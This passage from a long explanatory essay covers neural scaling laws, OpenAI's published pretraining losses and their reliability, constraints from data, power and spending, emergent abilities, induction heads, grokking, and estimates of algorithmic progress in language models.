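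*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes one explanation for these diminishing returns, which is that text contains a few common patterns and many rare ones. Suppose the *n*th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+a), and a network learns the common patterns first. If the number of patterns it has room for is proportional to N, the ones it misses add up to an error proportional to 1/N^a, which is the size term in the formula. Each equal addition of weights therefore reduces the error by less than the last, because the patterns left to learn are rarer.

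The constants in Hoffmann's formula later needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, refitted the formula to data points recovered from a chart in the 2022 paper. The published curve fitted the points poorly, and its error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken hundreds of thousands of training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors traced the fault to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

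The new fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, a hundred times more compute removes about 56% of Chinchilla's reducible loss instead of half, so the example barely changes. The floor changes more, leaving Chinchilla's loss only 0.16 above it instead of 0.25. Two fits to largely the same experiments therefore give considerably different estimates of how much room for improvement was left.

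### What a lower loss says about intelligence

In the worked example, a hundred times more compute lowers the total loss by 6%. If the gain were spread evenly across tokens, the model would assign each correct token about 13% more probability, which seems small for such a large increase in compute.

But the gain could be spread unevenly across tokens. Suppose it all came from one token in fifty, perhaps the tokens that complete a step in a proof or calculation. The loss on each of those would drop by about 6.1, enough to raise the token's probability from 0.2% to nearly 100%. The model would have gained a real skill. The same fall in average loss could instead come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and phrasing everywhere. The formula predicts only the average loss, so its prediction is the same in both cases.

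Comparing models with people on this measure doesn't help much either. For *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues had people predict the next token in web text. The participants did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far from AGI. Models were therefore already superhuman at next-token prediction when they weren't at most other tasks, and no particular loss marks human-level ability overall.

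The scaling law shows that the current training method keeps working across a huge range of sizes without a change of design. This supports the scaling view, because the method could easily have stopped improving at some size. But the abilities needed for AGI may not be among the patterns a model learns as its prediction error falls, or the compute may become unaffordable before a model reaches them.

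### OpenAI's loss figures

AI companies normally keep their models' losses secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. It measured each base model on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of the training data. In the post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity.

Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later stages as ways to draw it out. His reason is that prediction is equivalent to compression. If a model assigns a probability *p* to a token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is about 1.3 bits per token. A model has to find more of the structure behind varied text or code to compress it further.

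Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a loss curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Capability score |
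|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | not given |

These probabilities are geometric means calculated from the losses. They are much higher than Chinchilla's 14%, mostly because code is more predictable than general text, so the two sets of losses are not directly comparable.

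The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly for years and then quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

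The two slopes are less certain than they look, because a line with one bend is described by four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), which is a lot to estimate from about a dozen models. The loss also fell unevenly over the period covered by the first line, by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. Over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen to 0.76, an average drop of about 0.06 a year.

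### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look alike

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that their base models are close together on the chart, but the models' abilities are far apart. METR estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The newsletter Understanding AI reports estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's estimate is therefore around 6 hours, about 90 times GPT-4's.

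Most of the gap comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. It added reinforcement learning and had models write out intermediate reasoning, neither of which affects a loss measured on the base model. The clearest case is GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss but capability scores 15.5 points apart. IT之家 reports that the pretraining losses of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also hardly differed, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

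The change also appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best capability score grew about 90% faster from April 2024, during OpenAI's nearly flat stretch. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up. The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up reinforcement learning, reasoning text and the compute used for answers within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

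OpenAI may also have used some of its progress in pretraining to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction. It charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $5 for GPT-4o fourteen months later. Prices are weak evidence about costs, but if a much smaller network matched GPT-4's loss, pretraining had improved considerably even though the loss had not fallen.

So a loss figure can badly understate how capable a finished system is. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but ranking released models by loss can put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5, for example, predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

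### How far to trust the measurements

Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, which tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. Without a correction, the chart could have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the later acceleration look sharper than it was. This tokenizer change could not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

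The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. All the models are tested on the same files, so an unusually easy or hard selection would shift all the results together and affect comparisons between them less. The greater risk is that a small set of one company's code doesn't represent what models can do. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

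A related problem is that the training data changed from model to model. A developer who adds more code to the training data can lower the loss on code without making the model better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore compared their own experimental models using question-answering tests rather than loss on a fixed text. OpenAI similarly concedes that, because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. The change in training data seems a more serious problem than the size of the test set, because an internal codebase covers a narrow kind of text and programming has become a commercial priority.

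Nobody knows the floor for this code either. If it were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the reducible loss. If it were 0.7, the same step would have removed 71%. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but that would make the measure hard to use as evidence, because a flattening curve could mean either that models had stopped improving or that they were about to improve a lot.

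Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each uses its own test text, training mix and tokenizer. Anthropic's published loss curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but a lower loss on one chart would not mean a better model. Measuring loss per character instead of per token, on a shared test text, would remove part of the problem.

Despite these doubts, the 2026 fall is probably at least partly real, because a drop of about 0.15 is much larger than the differences among the models from GPT-4 to o3. But the doubts make it unwise to treat the sevenfold acceleration as a precise measure of how much faster AI is improving.

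### Text, power and money

The scaling law holds only while developers can keep increasing the inputs, and text may be the first to run short. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. In the table of hundredfold steps, the third row needs 140 trillion tokens, about half the central estimate, and the last row needs nearly five times that estimate.

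Developers can get more out of the available text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, until they added practically nothing. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would come close to the amount required in the last row, so the shortage seems likely to make further improvement gradually harder rather than stop it suddenly.

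Developers can also train models on synthetic text, which is text written by models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Every model undersampled rare words and facts, so the next one saw even fewer of them, and over the generations the output became repetitive and sometimes nonsensical. However, hardly any developer would discard the human-written text, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the models' error stayed bounded when synthetic text accumulated alongside the original data.

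Synthetic text is most useful when something other than the model checks it. A model can write a thousand proofs or programs, a proof checker or test suite can reject the wrong ones, and the next model can learn from the rest. The checks add information that the first model lacked. No comparable check exists for historical explanations or advice, so synthetic text adds far more to the supply of training data in mathematics and programming than elsewhere.

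The formula also doesn't account for differences in data quality. Patel and Han trained models on public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data alone gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 59,000 times fewer than Chinchilla, so the figure may not hold for large models. But it suggests that a developer who runs out of new text can still improve its models by selecting data better.

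Power limits how much computing a developer can do in one place. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would stay on its growth trend until 2026, when companies would finish the first 1-gigawatt sites. The prediction was about right on the size of the sites. In September 2026, the largest operating site in Epoch AI's ranking of AI data centres was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts.

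A one-gigawatt site could do the computation in the third row of the table. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the site holds 500,000 chips and finishes 5.9 × 10^27 operations in about four and a half months. The last row would need a hundred such sites running for the same time, drawing a total of 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce this, but they would have to be a hundred times as efficient to bring it down to one gigawatt.

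Money may run out sooner. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned investment was up 77% on the year before. Epoch AI has estimated that chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year. At those rates, the companies could buy about 2.3 times as much compute each year, well short of the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs over the past decade. Companies can make up the difference for a while by training for longer or by moving chips from serving customers to training. To sustain fourfold growth through spending alone, they would have to triple their investment every year, raising it from $725 billion to more than $6 trillion in two years.

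By this arithmetic, one more hundredfold step beyond the table's second row is feasible at enormous cost, but another after that would require major changes in chips or methods. The total gain from both steps would be less than 0.1, according to the formula.

### Whether pretraining hit a wall

Claims that scaling up pretraining no longer improved models became common in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to supply training data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed, writing that there was no wall.

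GPT-4.5 then seemed to support Sutskever's view. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model, and it was expensive to run. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers and offer a much cheaper one in its place. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

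OpenAI's figures show that larger models were still getting better at prediction even then. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than the smaller GPT-4o's 0.904. But the return on the money had changed. The reasoning model o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, scored higher without any comparable improvement in its base model, so a company with another billion dollars to spend had good reason to put it into reinforcement learning.

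The drop in 2026 is evidence against a permanent plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving while reasoning methods got the attention. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, had made a similar claim when Gemini 3 was released in November 2025. He credited much of the model's gain to better pretraining and saw no sign of a limit to further gains, but Google did not publish losses.

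The plateau may have been largely specific to OpenAI. gw, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that account, the bend in METR's fit reflects one company catching up rather than a lasting change of pace. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation to beat. The explanation is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the fall came mostly from long-term research and investment in compute.

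But ruling out a wall doesn't confirm the scaling view. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and Raschka notes that a plot against training compute would be more informative. Without one, nobody outside the company can check whether the losses fell in 2026 because OpenAI used more compute, as the old curve would predict, or whether they departed from that curve.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, so most of these models had at most five times GPT-4's compute. With Hoffmann's exponents, five times more compute, split evenly between model size and training data, removes less than a quarter of the reducible loss. That much extra compute seems far too little to explain the difference between GPT-4 and the Claude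 models of 2026.

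## Whether gradual growth produces new abilities suddenly

The scaling law predicts a smooth fall in average loss, but some individual skills seem to appear suddenly. If they do, increasing the inputs can give a model a new kind of ability without any change to its design. The jumps could also come from how researchers score the tests, in which case they would be weak evidence about the models themselves.

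### Abilities that small models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the version with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models also improve sharply, but at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion weights. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

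In another example, greater scale made up for what looked like a missing part in the design. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance once it had 540 billion weights and about eight times the training compute of the largest GPT-3. A model that reads in both directions might still have needed less compute.

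The size at which a model gains an ability also depends on how the model is built and trained, and improving these can lower it. A smaller version of PaLM, with 62 billion weights, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, though each had more than twice as many weights. Wei and colleagues think the reasons may include better training data and a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits.

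### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

The jump may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets an answer of *n* tokens right with probability *p*^*n*. For an answer of 50 tokens:

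| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 21.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress, but counting only perfect answers makes the model appear to fail and then suddenly succeed. A smooth gain can still be large. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that token about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010.

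Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it will often seem to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on four GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models' accuracy jumped with size, but the jump disappeared when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise.

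This convincingly explains many reported cases, and Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of it on six BIG-Bench tasks. As small models grew, they assigned steadily more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models can never have emergent abilities.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail score but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the answer depends on how the score relates to mastering the task. The jump can be real for someone using the model, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But it gives no reason to think that the larger model works differently.

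### Thresholds in the loss

Some abilities still appear at a threshold when tests are scored more finely. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights followed the same curve, so performance depended on loss rather than size. Because loss falls smoothly as models grow, a threshold in loss also appears as a threshold in size.

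To answer Schaeffer's objection, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, and this did improve before the threshold. But a model that is guessing at random can improve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on a random choice averages 1.5, since it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had used a smooth change in Brier score as evidence that LaMDA's jumps weren't real.

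Even so, Du and colleagues found that scores begin to rise once loss falls below 2.2, and that they climb gradually rather than jump. They used finer-grained scoring only on the exams, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and training text.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later found the same pattern in a simpler setting, using small transformers trained to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Most of the models learned to resume an interrupted sequence when their loss fell to nearly the same level, about 0.065, although the larger models reached that level with fewer training examples. They learned to continue a sequence already under way at a higher loss, slightly above 0.1, which shows that two closely related skills can have different thresholds.

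A size threshold can also be a hard limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve unless it has enough layers, because it has to follow one clue to the next. A model with enough layers can therefore solve a problem that a shallower one can't, even though they differ in design only in how many copies of the same layer they have.

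### One training run or many

Most of this research plots one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The split also appeared on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

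The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing a failure at the smaller size and a success at the larger one. That would look like a threshold between the two sizes, even though only the probability of success had changed.

But Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size. No one-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a single series of models would have placed the minimum too high.

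Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took an existing one with half a billion weights, reset its last layers in 80 different ways and continued training each copy on news text mixed with some exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice format and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format consistently. Some of the well-known jumps in exam scores may therefore come from learning the answer format rather than the subject.

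### Induction heads

Researchers have to look inside a network to determine whether it has started to solve a problem in a new way, because test scores can't establish this. They have done so in some detail with small models.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a mechanism that continues repeated patterns in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention in a transformer runs through several parallel units called heads. Suppose a story introduces "Clarissa Quill" and later mentions "Clarissa" again, and that each name is one token. A head in an early layer has already marked "Quill" as the token that came after "Clarissa". At the second "Clarissa", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the token with that mark and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. This works for names that never appeared in the training data, because the induction head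 follows a rule rather than recalling memorised pairs.

In every multi-layer model Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads form early in training, over a short period. The model's ability to use context improves sharply at the same time. They measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much the extra context helps. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement came at that point too. When they switched off the heads in small models, most of the benefit of context disappeared.

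The evidence is strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and Olsson and colleagues call their general case preliminary and indirect. The evidence still avoids Schaeffer's objection, because the sudden change appears in the loss itself. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a cleaner example, in which a small network had to label an item using two labelled examples in its input. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels at random, and its progress stalled. Then induction heads formed, the loss dropped to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

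*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden shifts in several continuous measures at once, including the length and variety of the words a model produces. Such shifts are compatible with a smooth scaling law, because a model's average loss combines many skills and can fall smoothly even if each skill improves abruptly at a different time.

### Grokking

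Grokking is delayed learning, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how this happens in one small transformer. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

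By then the network was adding by rotation. On a circle divided into 113 steps, 100 is an angle of 318.6 degrees and 50 is 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after a full turn, which is the angle for 37. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with the standard formulas from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

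It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On a single circle, 36 and 38 would score almost as well as 37, since they are only 3.2 degrees away. The network therefore uses five circles, on which neighbouring answers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the calculation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five circles, and the results improved slightly when they removed everything else.

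They could then track the rotation method during training, well before it affected the test results. The network first memorised the examples. The rotation method then grew steadily, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still dominated the network's output. Finally, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers, and accuracy rose sharply. Training without any such penalty produced no grokking. Test accuracy therefore jumped only after the network had gradually built its new method.

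*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports grokking and the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same task.

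Looking up memorised answers and adding by rotation are different kinds of mechanism, but the same process of small corrections produced both in the same network. This is good evidence for Gwern's suggestion that a network can move from memorising sums to using a procedure for addition. It also means that a new mechanism doesn't have to be designed by somebody. But modular addition is a tiny, exact task, and the network was trained on nearly a third of all possible questions. Nobody has traced the development of anything like scientific judgement or long-term planning in this way.

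### The abilities OpenAI matched to its losses

OpenAI's Pachocki applies a similar idea to the company's own models. In the post that gave their losses, he associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99 and productive use of chain of thought (intermediate text that a model writes before it answers) with a loss of about 0.91. Below 0.8, he reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and the first groundbreaking results came from a model with a loss of about 0.76.

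Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

Because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, the matches are weak evidence that the loss caused the abilities. Anything else that improved over the same years, such as reinforcement learning, would match the abilities about as well.

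The levels also depend on how one defines the abilities. Wei and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps began to help LaMDA on mathematical word problems at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Pachocki may have a higher standard of proficiency in mind, but then the level of 0.91 depends partly on where he sets that standard.

A more serious problem is that his account can explain almost any result. He can attribute an ability that appears when the loss falls to pretraining, and one that appears without a fall, as happened between GPT-4o and o1, to later training that drew out something already there. OpenAI could test this by giving the same later training to base models with losses of, say, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.76. If only the last could solve open problems, however much reinforcement learning the others received, the case for a threshold would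 be much stronger. The mathematics problems come closest to such a test, because OpenAI asked successive models similar questions, but its post doesn't separate the effect of the lower loss from that of other changes.

### Predicting the next threshold

Developers can sometimes predict a model's score on a task chosen in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI avoided the all-or-nothing problem by extrapolating the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself.

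Charlie Snell and colleagues tried a different method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate the size at which the ability would appear without it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is useful but well short of the hundredfold increases that matter for long-range forecasts.

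The work on random variation suggests that even a good forecast should be a probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a training run acquires the skill and how well a successful run performs. Frontier developers can't easily do this, because they can't afford to repeat their largest runs. Nanda's method of tracking a mechanism before it affects the score is also promising, but it requires knowing what the mechanism is. Nanda's team understood the finished network before going back to find the early signs.

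None of these methods can identify an ability that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If the loss kept falling at the rate METR fitted for 2026, new models would reach that range about five months after a model at 0.76.

Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other company had agreed. Such a limit might still be a useful point at which to stop and test. But four matches made in hindsight are too few to show that abilities will arrive at particular losses, let alone that the abilities AGI still needs will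 do so.

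## How much progress came from better methods rather than more computing power

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by making better use of the same amount. The supercar analogy covers only the first. If most of the gains came from new methods, the analogy misdescribes how AI improved, and anyone who expects the trend to continue is assuming more inventions as well as more spending.

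### Pricing a method in compute

Researchers compare progress from better methods with progress from more computing power by using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method needs 10^20 operations to reach a loss that takes the old one 3 × 10^20, the gain is 3.

Some methods save a constant factor, so a gain of 3 on a small model is still 3 on a huge one. At fourfold yearly growth in compute, that is worth about ten months of waiting. Other methods improve the exponent of the scaling curve, which makes each further increase in compute go further. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.05 for the old method and C^−0.06 for the new one, where C is training compute, and the two are equal at 10^20 operations. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs (C/10^20)^0.2 times as much:

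| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^17.6 | 0.4 |
| 10^20 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 10^22.4 | 2.5 |
| 10^24 | 10^24.8 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 10^27.2 | 16 |

Such a method is easy to miss because a researcher who tested it at 10^18 operations (the first row) would find it worse than the old one and might drop it.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

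The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected the published results of hundreds of language models and fitted a scaling law with an added term for the year, so that a later model could do better than its size and data predicted. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). Over roughly a decade, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

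Newer models were usually also bigger, so a fit to historical data can't easily separate the benefit of better methods from the benefit of size. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They varied one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for turning error rates into weight changes) or the way the network represents word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9. Presumably some of them fix the same weakness, so the second adds less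 once the first is in place.

Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks) raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of about 290-fold.

### LSTMs against transformers

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the change of architecture. Before the transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, where learned gates control what stays. At the end of a long passage, it can use a name from the first line only if the name has stayed in that memory at every step, whereas a transformer can attend to the name directly.

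Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of model sizes, with up to about 20 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as it does when a method improves the scaling exponent.

The researchers also built a "retro" transformer without most of the refinements made since 2017. It was less efficient than the modern transformer, but as compute grew, its loss fell at almost the same rate. The refinements had therefore reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at each scale.

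They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's 2020 advice | 352 |
| From Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Refinements that save a constant factor | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's estimate. The Chinchilla row is unusual because developers kept the same network design and changed only how they divided compute between weights and text. The gain from this change grows with scale, since the old and new advice on dividing compute agree for small models but diverge as models get larger.

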